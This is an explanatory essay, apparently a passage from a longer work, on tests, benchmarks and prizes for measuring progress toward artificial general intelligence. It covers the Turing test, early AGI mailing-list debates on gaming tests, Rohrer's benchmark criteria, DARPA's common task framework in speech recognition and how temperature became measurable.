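# Tests and prizes for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence

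## What are AGI tests and AGI prizes, and where did the idea come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do or learn roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. Its opposite is narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Researchers still disagree about exactly how to word a definition of AGI, and they have spent decades proposing ways to tell whether anyone has built one or how close the latest machine has come.

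The best-known AGI test is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge follows a text conversation and tries to work out which party is the machine. Later proposals include puzzles, batteries of psychological tests, vocational exams and chores such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A few tests offer prize money. The Loebner Prize rewarded programs that did well in a version of the Turing test, the Hutter Prize pays for compressing text, and the ARC Prize pays for solving puzzles made of coloured grids.

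### Definition, test, benchmark, prize

People who argue about an "AGI test" may mean a definition of intelligence, an operational test, a benchmark or an inducement prize. The differences are easier to see in long-distance flight.

An engineer might define flying as sustained movement through the air under a machine's own power and control. Another engineer could accept that definition and still disagree about whether a machine that makes very long hops qualifies, because the definition doesn't include a way to test a particular machine.

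An operational test is a procedure whose outcome decides whether a term applies, without relying on a prior definition. For example, people who disagree about the nature of flying can still agree beforehand that a machine can fly if it completes a set course, say ten miles over open water and back.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It is like an aero club's table of how far each machine got over a fixed set of courses. The table ranks the machines and shows whether this year's are better than last year's, but it sets no threshold for what counts as flying. Once every machine finishes the longest course, the table can no longer rank them. AI researchers call this saturation when it happens to a benchmark.

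The prize for the first ocean crossing is an inducement prize, which is money promised in advance to whoever first meets a stated condition. It needs a test, such as whether the machine landed on the far shore, and it gives strangers a reason to try. It also gives them a reason to game the test, which means scoring well by a method that lacks the ability the test was meant to detect. For example, if the rules require only a crossing by air, a balloonist with a good wind can win, even though the sponsor hoped for better aeroplanes.

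The four are easier to confuse in psychology and AI. The psychologist E. G. Boring merged two of them in 1923 when he wrote that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) includes his line among 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter thought that many of these meant the same thing, and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is a definition in the sense of the flying example, and nobody can use it to test a machine until someone chooses the goals and the environments.

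*What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, shows how much work that choice involves. It considers the idea that an AGI should be able to do economically important jobs. To test this, someone would have to draw up a canonical list of the jobs, write a vocational exam for each and give machines all the exams. For lorry drivers, the exam could be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence.

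Passing an operational test also won't convince people who never accepted the test. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that Huang was using Fridman's test, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Kahn wrote that few AI researchers accept this test and that they do not agree on a better one. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used a very different test in their 2023 contract, which defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

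### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. The paper warns that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race between equals, each afraid to be second. Gubrud used the term, which few people noticed, for machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace a human mind in any operation that would otherwise need one.

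The term came up again independently a few years later, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial because, as he explained in a later interview with MIRI, narrow AI is real AI too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but that implied that everyone else's work was "weak", which seemed rude to the people who had built Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,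 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001.

Goertzel did not love the phrase "artificial general intelligence". No real system will ever be totally general, he says, since each will be better at some problems than at others. Nor is "intelligence" clear, because outside very abstract mathematics "nobody has a totally clear idea what it means." In the preface to their book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin also wrote that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". Loosely, they meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve new ones. That definition is clear enough to mark off a research programme but too vague for judging whether a system qualifies because, as Kahn objects, it leaves open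 what degree is reasonable and which problems count.

The new name caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they saw colleagues training computers to master single tasks such as games and wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, found the term pejorative because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time. Much of the "narrow" work on games later helped advance the whole field. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no general intelligence to build, because different problems require different abilities, some of which conflict with each other.

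Bryson's complaint bears on testing because researchers who distinguish AGI from narrow AI should be able to tell which of the two a given machine is. In the mid-2000s, they had few machines to offer as examples. Goertzel (2007) told an audience that there had been "distressingly little research" on systems able to reflect on themselves, learn creatively and adapt. Any such system would be weak at first, so its builders would need a way to show that it was an early form of general intelligence and not just a narrow program.

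### The exchange on the AGI mailing list

Chuck Esterbrook raised that problem on the AGI mailing list, where Goertzel and others in the new field discussed their work. The exchange took place in 2006 or early 2007. It mentions the Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, and appears earlier in the archive than a message signed "Ben G" that replies to one dated 19 April 2007.

Esterbrook began with the Loebner Prize, which most of the AI community seemed to shun. He was glad that someone had set up a contest modeled on Turing's test, but he thought a machine with general intelligence might fail it because it ran too slowly, had no experience of human life or had only primitive language. He wrote that it would be a pity to overlook such a machine, since even a "baby" AGI would be very exciting. The Turing test also tests some abilities only indirectly, such as functioning in space and time.

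So he asked whether anyone could devise a similar test for machines, with tasks chosen so that any machine that passed them all would very probably be a baby AGI. He suggested looking for adaptiveness, robustness, learning and reflective control, and he liked Goertzel's definition of intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". He also asked whether people building AGI systems already had such tests, and whether the work was worth doing yet or was premature because AGI was so far off.

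Goertzel had already thought about this because people from the nonprofit world had told him that it would be relatively easy to raise money for an AGI prize, along the lines of the Hutter Prize or the Methuselah Mouse Prize, which rewarded scientists for extending the lives of mice. But he could not think of a good condition for awarding it, because all the tests that come naturally in the course of AGI engineering were "simply too easy to 'game.'"

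In his first example, his team had spent months getting Novamente, its AI system, to learn to play fetch. This was a sensible exercise for the team because the point was the learning, but it would be useless as a prize condition. A programmer can write a program that plays fetch without learning anything (find the object, walk to it, pick it up, bring it back), and a judge who sees only the returned ball cannot tell the two programs apart.

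The other example is more troubling because psychologists designed its tests to reveal how a mind develops. Jean Piaget gave children small problems to find out what stage their thinking had reached. In a famous one, the experimenter pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one and asks whether there is now more water. Goertzel pointed to *Computational Developmental Psychology*, a book in which Thomas Shultz turned such tasks into computer problems and tested learning algorithms on them. Shultz's neural networks, of a type that adds new units as it trains, did better than decision trees and some other methods. Goertzel thought they solved the tasks in an interesting but narrow way, nothing like the way a general intelligence would. Shultz was not trying to trick anyone, but his networks could have competed for a prize for passing Piaget's tasks, had there been one.

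Goertzel pointed out that a test can work well for people who sincerely want to build an AGI but be worthless once someone is willing to game it. This matters for any test with prize money, because a contestant gets paid for taking a shortcut on fetch, whereas a builder who does so only fools himself.

Goertzel instead proposed an examination in a simulated world. Human children and AI systems would control the same humanoid "child agent" through the same interface, which he thought feasible because many children are good at video games. Child psychologists would play a "teacher agent" and set tasks modelled on Piaget's and on more modern ones. The AI would receive the instructions as text, which a speech synthesiser could read aloud to the children. In one version, the teacher could talk but the child agent would only act, so that an otherwise able system would not fail because of weak language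 skills. The psychologists would judge whether the AI had mastered a given cognitive level, not whether it could pass for a child, as in a Turing test. Goertzel expected them to be able to assess an unfamiliar kind of mind because they already worked with autistic children and others whose thinking is unusual.

He also sketched a cheaper test. An examiner would interact with the AI in a simulated world, then ask it yes-or-no questions about what had just happened. Someone would have to choose the situations and questions carefully.

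Goertzel did not explain why the psychologists' examination would be harder to game than fetch. The tasks themselves give little protection, since they are similar to ones that Shultz's networks had solved. Any protection has to come from the examiner, who can change the task on the spot, follow up an odd answer and notice when a machine seems to have passed without the ability being tested. Testing children through the same interface also helps, because their results show how a child at a given level performs with it, so a clumsy control scheme does not count against the machine alone. The drawback of relying on an examiner is that the score depends on expert opinion, which is awkward when prize money is at stake.

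Goertzel developed the idea further in 2008, when he proposed a set of "AGI Preschool Tests" for systems that control a body in a 3D world. He and Vladimir Bugaj published a paper on the preschool in 2009. According to a university *Paper Summary* of their work, one attraction of the preschool was that it didn't demand an adult's knowledge, as the Turing test does, while the field was still looking for the basic principles of learning. Goertzel still had trouble measuring partial progress, meaning progress toward AGI by a system that does not yet have it. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) offered a theory to explain the difficulty.

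### Two open questions

Esterbrook and Goertzel left two questions unanswered. One is whether any test resists gaming. The standard precaution today is a private test set, which organisers withhold from developers so that nobody can train a system on its tasks. Burnell and colleagues recommend private sets because a system's score reveals little about its general intelligence if it has already seen the answers.

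Secrecy would not have fixed Goertzel's examples, though. A program written to play fetch will fetch a ball it has never seen, and a network trained on one batch of Piaget problems may well solve a hidden batch of the same kind. Their weakness is in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Exams written for people are a common example when machines take them. Mitchell points out that a machine that scores well on the bar exam may be unable to do what a person with the same score could. The exam relies on an assumption about human candidates that nobody has checked for machines.

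Some proposals still rely on a live examiner. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge may set any task lasting several days without revealing it in advance. In *The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, a post on the community forum of DeepLearning.AI, Ng's teaching company, a reader doubted that a human examiner could invent anything new enough to be free of known patterns. In March 2026, Kahn reported, Google DeepMind announced a contest with a $200,000 prize pool for outside researchers who build better tests, a problem Goertzel had been unable to solve.

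Esterbrook also asked whether it was too early to want a test at all. Goertzel's team was building Novamente without a test that would have satisfied a sceptic, and his remark about sincere builders suggests that, for their own purposes, they could manage with tests that anybody could game. On that view, a rigorous test can wait until somebody has a machine to show. The opposing view is that without a rigorous test, the builders cannot know whether months of work on fetch have brought them any closer to general intelligence.

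## Why might a test be needed before building AGI?

Some researchers think it is never too early for a test, because the test has to come before the machine. They argue that research needs a goal clear enough for people to tell success from failure, which an operational test provides and the word "intelligence" does not. They also argue that if nobody picks a test until the machine exists, its builders can pick one that makes it look good. Different people contributed different parts of this argument, and some of those people would not accept its conclusion.

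### Telling success from failure

In April 2007, on the Singularity mailing list, Joshua Fox asked people building AGI what evidence they had that their designs would work. Goertzel answered that he could not prove Novamente would work, and he called the lack of a definition of AGI a red herring. Mike Tintner strongly disagreed and wanted a definition, even if only as a starting point, so long as it was "one that poses concrete challenges and focusses the mind". He thought the Turing test was popular because it did this. He had found no good definition on Goertzel's site or in his papers, which made him doubt the project.

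Tintner then offered his own definition, which he called very crude. An AGI should be able to pursue a goal with only a rough idea of how to reach it, get around unfamiliar obstacles, invent new rules (including ones that break the old rules) and learn related activities. His example was a robot that learns soccer as people do. Someone teaches it a few principles, such as running toward the goal with the ball or passing to a teammate, and shows it a few games. It learns the rest by playing, and finds new passes, kicks and routes to goal. It then has to learn other field and court sports, such as Gaelic football, hockey and basketball, in the same way. Tintner suspected this was too ambitious for a first goal and suggested starting with a robot that learns to run very different kinds of maze.

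Tintner's test is better than Goertzel's game of fetch because it includes other sports. A programmer could write a soccer player by hand, but would have to start again for hockey, and could not write the next player in advance if the judges kept the sport secret. Tintner did not ask for secrecy. He also did not specify how well the robot must play or how many games it may watch, so two judges could disagree about whether the same robot had passed.

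Brandon Rohrer made the same complaint about the field around 2009 in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*. When people asked AGI researchers what their aim was and how they would recognise success, the researchers had to admit that they did not yet know.

But plenty of research has gone ahead without a good answer to those questions. The senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which asked for no deliverables. Teams gave small demonstrations, and one interviewee recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" Such funding can support work that nobody writing a scoring rule would have anticipated. It also depends on a small community whose members all talk to each other. Some of the interviewees thought metrics took over when the field grew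 too large to coordinate through personal contacts. AGI researchers had a similar problem in 2009, when Rohrer thought their backgrounds were too varied for easy consensus.

### Why the word "intelligence" is not enough

James Ratcliff, replying in the same 2007 discussion, wrote that everybody wanted intelligence but he could not work out "what exactly it is supposed to do". He could see only two possible goals for it, either a single task such as compressing text or "the overwhelming goal of Everything."

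*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that requiring a machine to match a human settles very little. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, way to add up performance on them, or limit on time and resources. Humans are also not fully general in any formal sense.

Disputes about language models show the effect. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) contrasts several views. A team that studied GPT-4 thought people could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that such models are intelligent and understand language. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, said that AI systems were not as smart as a cat because they reason and plan poorly. David Krakauer and colleagues saw little reason to expect intelligence from models that get their abilities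 from enormous size. Nguyen thinks these people are judging different things (performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency) under one name.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to assess the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on psychological tests and on how efficiently a system learns new skills (François Chollet's approach). It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve less weight than the fact that they differ.

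Nguyen notes that many important concepts resist precise definition, but he worries that concepts also determine what counts as evidence and progress, so without a shared concept each research programme judges its own success. This has happened before. Early AI researchers each picked a capability, such as reasoning or language, and what counted as "intelligence" shifted as machines succeeded at tasks that people had thought hard.

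### Rohrer's case for a benchmark

"A benchmark implies a goal," Rohrer wrote, and he thought a shared benchmark could do so even for AGI researchers who disagree about what the finished machine should be. Each group would work on whatever would raise its own score most, which might be vision for one and logical reasoning for another, without having to agree on which matters more. The final goal would emerge from these separate efforts. Rohrer suspected that this might even suit research better than a long-term goal set at the outset, because nobody can foresee where research will lead, but he admitted that it would take "a good deal of confidence in the benchmark."

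He proposed seven criteria for choosing one:

- Fitness: success on the benchmark has to mean solving the right problem.
- Breadth: the tasks should require many kinds of problem solving, without special knowledge built in for each. Machines had already reached human level in narrow areas such as chess and medical diagnosis, and the ability had not carried over to other tasks.
- Specificity: the result should be a number. A pass-or-fail test such as Turing's is little help in comparing machines that are all far from passing. Rohrer suggested that graders could calibrate such tests against people of different ages, or even against other species.
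- Low cost: testing should not use up too much time, money or power. A benchmark that nobody can compute has no practical value, which is a difficulty for the formula Legg and Hutter proposed for scoring intelligence.
- Simplicity: someone with a high-school education should be able to understand what the benchmark measures. Rohrer thought this desirable but not essential, mainly because it helps with funders and the press.
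- Range: the same benchmark should work for crude systems and for ones that exceed human performance.
- Task focus: the score should depend on what a system does and not on how it works, so that neural networks and hand-written rules compete on equal terms.

Some goals in designing a test conflict with each other. A broad set of tasks is rarely cheap or simple, and partial credit makes it harder to keep it so. When the forecasting platform Metaculus asked for ideas for an AGI benchmark, one commenter wanted to break a task such as reacting to an unfamiliar road sign into steps and test each step, but conceded that this would be a lot of work for designers and developers.

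Fitness is the hardest to satisfy. Rohrer imagined a company that cares about health and safety and measures itself by the number of injuries its employees report. The simplest way to get a perfect score is for nobody to do any work, but the injury count leaves out other things the company wants, such as staying in business and keeping its staff satisfied. This failure differs from that of the program that fakes learning to play fetch, because the idle company's employees really are uninjured.

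This argument is somewhat circular, because a benchmark is supposed to give direction to people who have not agreed on a goal, but Rohrer says that a fit benchmark reflects their goals. He saw the problem, and hoped that choosing a benchmark would sharpen the discussion. He also advised against waiting for one that everybody accepts, and preferred several that many researchers would find useful. This is a reasonable partial answer, because people can often reject a bad measure, such as a company's injury count, before they agree on a good one.

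### Speech recognition after Pierce

The best historical evidence that a shared test can rescue a field comes from speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter called *Whither Speech Recognition?* in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. In the abstract, reproduced in a slide history from IEEE (2021), he granted that the subject had glamour and money but called the results "less glamorous." He advised researchers to ask themselves why they were in the field and "what they can expect to accomplish." Pierce had already reviewed American work on machine translation, and according to the statistician David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), that review reduced the work to almost nothing for decades.

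DARPA paid for some speech research until the mid-1970s and then stopped for about ten years. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s with a programme centred on evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

Donoho, following the linguist Mark Liberman, calls the method the Common Task Framework. The organisers publish training data with the right answer attached to each example. Competitors all work on the same task of predicting those answers. A referee then runs each entry on data the competitors have never seen and reports the score automatically.

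In speech recognition, the data are recordings with transcripts, and the usual score is the word error rate. The referee calculates it by adding up the words a system got wrong, missed or inserted, and dividing by the number of words in the correct transcript. A system that gets three words wrong, misses two and inserts one in a 100-word passage has an error rate of 6%. Researchers could agree on this score even if they disagreed about whether the system understood anything.

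Liberman summarized the experience by saying that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. A rate that starts at 40% and falls by a tenth every year is about 14% after ten years. Most gains are small, and even a 1% improvement can be worth celebrating. DARPA later applied versions of the method to machine translation, fingerprint recognition, reading printed text and other problems. Donoho concludes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically.

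This is good evidence, with some reservations. Computers also became much faster over those decades, and data became more plentiful. Common tasks are simplest to set up where right answers are easy to collect, and those may be the problems that suit machine learning anyway. And if only programmes with evaluation could get money, there were no unevaluated programmes to compare them with. Wayne's tests served partly to persuade funders, which is a real benefit but not quite the one Rohrer had in mind.

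Benchmarking also narrowed the range of AI research. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, attribute AI's focus on ever-larger deep learning models to benchmarking. In a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they argue that when scientists need record accuracy to publish well, their safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. Church, who had helped to revive the data-driven approach in the 1990s, later wrote that he and his allies had only wanted their approach to be included and might have been "too successful", since little room remained for anything else.

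### From narrow goals to general ones

DARPA's common tasks are the strongest evidence for setting a test in advance, but they worked partly because they set aside the goal of general intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how early AI researchers promised to solve problems such as translation and object recognition within months or years. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. After such promises failed, DARPA replaced them with concrete problems.

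Freiesleben and Zezulka also explain what conclusions a score can support. They write M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models, A is further assumptions and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. A narrow conclusion needs only modest assumptions. The average error on a test estimates the average error on new examples from the same population if nobody trained the models on the test examples, the examples are independent draws from that population and there are enough of them. A speech test can come close to meeting these conditions because its makers can record more people of the same kind talking in the same way.

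It is much harder to say what the population is for general intelligence. Ratcliff suggested drawing up 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty and grading a machine on 100 of them. If the 100 are chosen at random, the machine's score on them is a fair estimate of how it would do on all 1,000, but not evidence that the 1,000 were a good choice for measuring general intelligence. The choice of tasks can matter a great deal even for ordinary benchmarks. *Position* (2026), a paper against judging research by its rankings, cites evidence of a "benchmark lottery", in which the ranking of the best method often depends more on the test set than on the method itself.

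Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. He thinks a critical bottleneck for AGI is turning its definition into performance measures that people can assess objectively, because AI developers can optimise for what they measure more directly than doctors or aircraft designers can. Benchmarks built on an operational definition may therefore let research advance even without an agreed concept of AGI or a full theory of intelligence. He suggests that AI systems are still poor at learning continually over long periods partly because the field has no strong benchmark for it.

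This adds a mechanism to Rohrer's idea but has the same weakness, because faster optimisation helps only if the benchmark is suitable. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows far more readily on grass than on a beach, because they have learned the background along with the animal. Developers who optimise hard for a flawed test of general intelligence could end up with a similar problem on a larger scale.

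### Tests chosen afterwards

Agreeing on a test early, even a flawed one, means that nobody can tailor it to a machine that does not exist yet. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, which affects company valuations, regulation and public research priorities. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of a definition that a company profits from, as they would if a firm wrote its own safety standard, though the definition may still be good. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes AI vendors' definitions as political instruments and objects to treating AGI as a milestone for the "winning" vendor to declare.

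Researchers can still be self-interested when they choose a test early. In 2009, when nobody had anything like an AGI, Rohrer warned that researchers might favour benchmarks on which their own systems would do well. People who choose early also know less about what to measure. A committee that had settled on chess before Deep Blue would have had an independent, objective test that measured the wrong thing. A test that stays fixed for years also gives developers more time to optimise for it.

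Metaculus considered addressing the last two problems with an annual event at which it would run new tasks on the most generally intelligent systems available, without telling developers the tasks beforehand. The organisers would commit to a procedure in advance but could still learn from each year's machines when writing the next set of tasks. The result would be a graded measure of generality rather than a yes or no. However, a higher score one year might mean only that the tasks were easier, unless the organisers found a way to keep the difficulty constant.

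### Recognising AGI in time

In the comments on the Metaculus proposal, one reader wrote that "one big purpose" of such a test would be to serve as a "legible fire alarm" that signals when to act. The reader cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who has argued that no such alarm exists. On this view, people need a test before AGI arrives because they have to recognise AGI before they can decide what to do about it.

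A test used as an alarm needs a threshold, but AGI may not have just one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. A system that can carry out scientific research on its own and a system that can do most paid work might arrive years apart and call for different responses, so an alarm set for one would go off too early or too late for the other.

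Much safety work does not need a test to warn of AGI. Aguilera Briones concedes that researchers can study how systems behave, and what risks they pose, without deciding whether to call them AGI. Nguyen goes further and argues that his own case for benchmarks reverses for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values of their designers or of humanity. Alignment depends on what a system must never do, and a good score cannot establish that the system will keep to its intended objectives in conditions unlike its training. He thinks researchers need clearer concepts and a better understanding of how the systems work to establish that.

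The argument for setting a test in advance is stronger for laws and contracts that use the word "AGI", because somebody will eventually have to decide whether it has been achieved. Without an agreed threshold, such as the $100 billion in profits that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wrote into their contract, each side could argue for whichever test suited it.

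## Can progress be made without first defining intelligence?

Many people who wanted to build AGI thought, for different reasons, that arguing about definitions and tests got in the way. Goertzel had a definition but found it of little use, others thought a sound definition was impossible, and still others expected one to come late, as definitions often do in science. More recently, some researchers have argued that AGI is a poor goal and that its lack of a test therefore doesn't matter.

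### Goertzel's definition

In his 1993 book *The Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. He then gave "complex" a mathematical meaning based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros contains very little information because a one-line program can print it. Goertzel's measure counts the patterns in an object and the patterns that emerge between it and its surroundings. Legg and Hutter later published a similar but more rigorous definition.

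Goertzel told the AGI mailing list around 2007 that, having done this, he had moved on to "more interesting things", such as how to build an intelligent system with a feasible amount of computing power. His theory implied that only a machine with infinite computing power could be truly general. Any real machine will achieve only some kinds of goals in some kinds of environments, and people might not understand the goals of a machine very unlike themselves.

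Goertzel suggested getting good grades at online universities as an example of a particular goal and environment. To connect the example with the theory, someone would have to prove how complex the goal and environment are, which he thought would be "very tedious and boring work". He concluded that such exercises don't bring AGI much closer, though they may help researchers avoid some conceptual pitfalls. One of these may be expecting a single machine to be good at everything.

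The online university is already a fairly clear operational test. A machine could enrol and people could read its transcript without proving anything about the complexity of grades. Goertzel gave up only the proof that the test follows from the definition. His own team could work without that proof, but a sceptic who asks why good grades should count as general intelligence would still have no answer.

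### Loosemore's circularity objection

Richard Loosemore, another member of the list, thought goal-based definitions of intelligence were worthless because deciding what counts as a goal takes intelligence. Nobody could say objectively what "getting good grades" means, he argued, because interpreting the phrase would take an entire intelligence. So a definition in terms of goals amounts to saying that intelligence is whatever an intelligent system would call intelligent. He made the same complaint about Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which defines the field in terms of agents and goals.

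In April 2007 Loosemore challenged the list to define intelligence in a way that met three conditions. The definition must not contain a term that only an intelligence can interpret. It must not be so broad that a program counts as intelligent for optimising anything at all. And it must not be pure mathematics that nobody can compare with the ordinary meaning of the word, which he likened to defining a unicorn in terms of measure theory.

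Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, responded to the challenge. He agreed that a definition should not be so broad that it counts a thermostat as intelligent, or a program that finds the best answer by trying every possibility. But he thought the charge of circularity went too far. People use their intelligence to create all their concepts, so by Loosemore's standard every meaningful definition is circular. He argued that "goal" is at least a simpler and clearer concept than "intelligence". Wang also didn't mind if a definition departed somewhat from ordinary usage, which he thought too messy to guide research.

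Wang's argument is more convincing than Loosemore's, at least for tests. Reading a thermometer takes a mind, but the reading is good enough because any two people with good eyesight will see the same number. Grading an essay also takes intelligence, and the grades are useful to the extent that graders agree. Loosemore's objection is stronger when judges have to infer a machine's goal. One observer may say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, while another sees only a strip of metal that bends. Examiners avoid this dispute when they set the goal themselves.

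A more drastic solution to the circularity is to define intelligence as whatever a certain test measures. The physicist P. W. Bridgman proposed defining all concepts this way in 1927, writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. But then nobody can object that the test measures intelligence badly, and two different tests measure two different things by definition.

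Psychologists have long argued about a version of this problem. Boring said that intelligence is what the tests measure. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), he was worried that psychologists had set aside most of what people mean by "intelligence" and kept the part their tests could measure, though people usually quote his line as a joke or to dismiss the question.

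### Wang's working definitions

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang later set out a fuller position, somewhere between Goertzel's impatience and Tintner's demand for a definition. He grants that research cannot wait for everybody to agree on a definition. Physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, without being defined first. But he distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people currently use a word, from a working definition, which a team adopts to set its own goal. The dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since it is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A conference reviewer can use that to decide whether a submission is on topic, but a team that used it as a goal would not know what to build.

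In 2007 Wang gave an example of how a working definition affects design. A team must decide whether its machine should forget things. It could make the machine forget at the same rate as an average person, give it some useful way of discarding information, or let it remember everything on the grounds that forgetting is a human weakness. The right choice depends on which features of the human mind the team regards as intelligence.

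Wang's paper puts this in symbols, describing a human as H = ⟨P, S, A⟩, where P, S and A are the sequences of the person's perceptions, internal states and actions. He describes a computer C in the same way, and a working definition specifies in what sense C must resemble H. A team that identifies intelligence with the structure of the brain needs all three sequences to match, so a test of behaviour alone would not be enough.

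Wang chooses between working definitions using four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap applied to the concept of probability. The definition should be similar to ordinary usage, so it has to apply to normal people without ruling out intelligent animals and machines. It should also be exact enough to decide real cases, fruitful enough to guide the people building the system, and simple. A definition that does well on one requirement often does badly on another, and researchers weigh the requirements differently.

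Wang defines intelligence as "the ability to adapt and work with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that meets it has limited computing power, responds in real time, accepts tasks it has not seen before and learns from experience. Solving more problems does not make a system more intelligent by this definition. Wang's example was that Windows XP is much more capable than Windows 3.1 but no more intelligent. In 2007 he thought it was too early to measure intelligence with numbers.

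Wang therefore doesn't think a researcher can do without a definition. People who call the debate a waste of time have one anyway, he says, and it shows in their goals and in how they judge results. This is plausible but hard to refute, since any choice a researcher makes could count as revealing a definition. More practically, he says a project can get into trouble if some design decisions are based on one meaning of "intelligence" and others on an incompatible one. Writing the definition down would at least help the team notice the conflict.

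### How temperature became measurable

Scientists measured temperature long before they had a satisfactory definition of it, as the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each workman marked the scale on his thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another."

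A common temperature scale needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but these were hard to find. In 1776, when readings of water's boiling point differed by several degrees Fahrenheit even among the best thermometers, the Royal Society appointed a committee to investigate. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The airless water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually got a more reliable fixed point from steam at standard pressure, but they also had to specify the vessel and where to put the thermometer.

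Thermometers that agree at the fixed points can still disagree between them. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in melting ice and 100 at the boiling point of water, then when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one only 26, according to figures from Chang's book in NYU's notes. Under Bridgman's view, these are three different quantities, so the readings don't conflict. But anyone who thinks temperature is a real property wants to know which reading is right, and trying to find out by experiment leads to a circularity. A thermometer infers the temperature X from something visible, such as the height Y of a liquid, using a law X = f(Y), and testing that law requires already knowing X.

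De Luc tried to get around this by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury came closest, reading 38.6°C in a mixture that should have been at 40°C, while alcohol read 33.7°C and water 19.2°C. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which the chemist John Dalton and others disputed.

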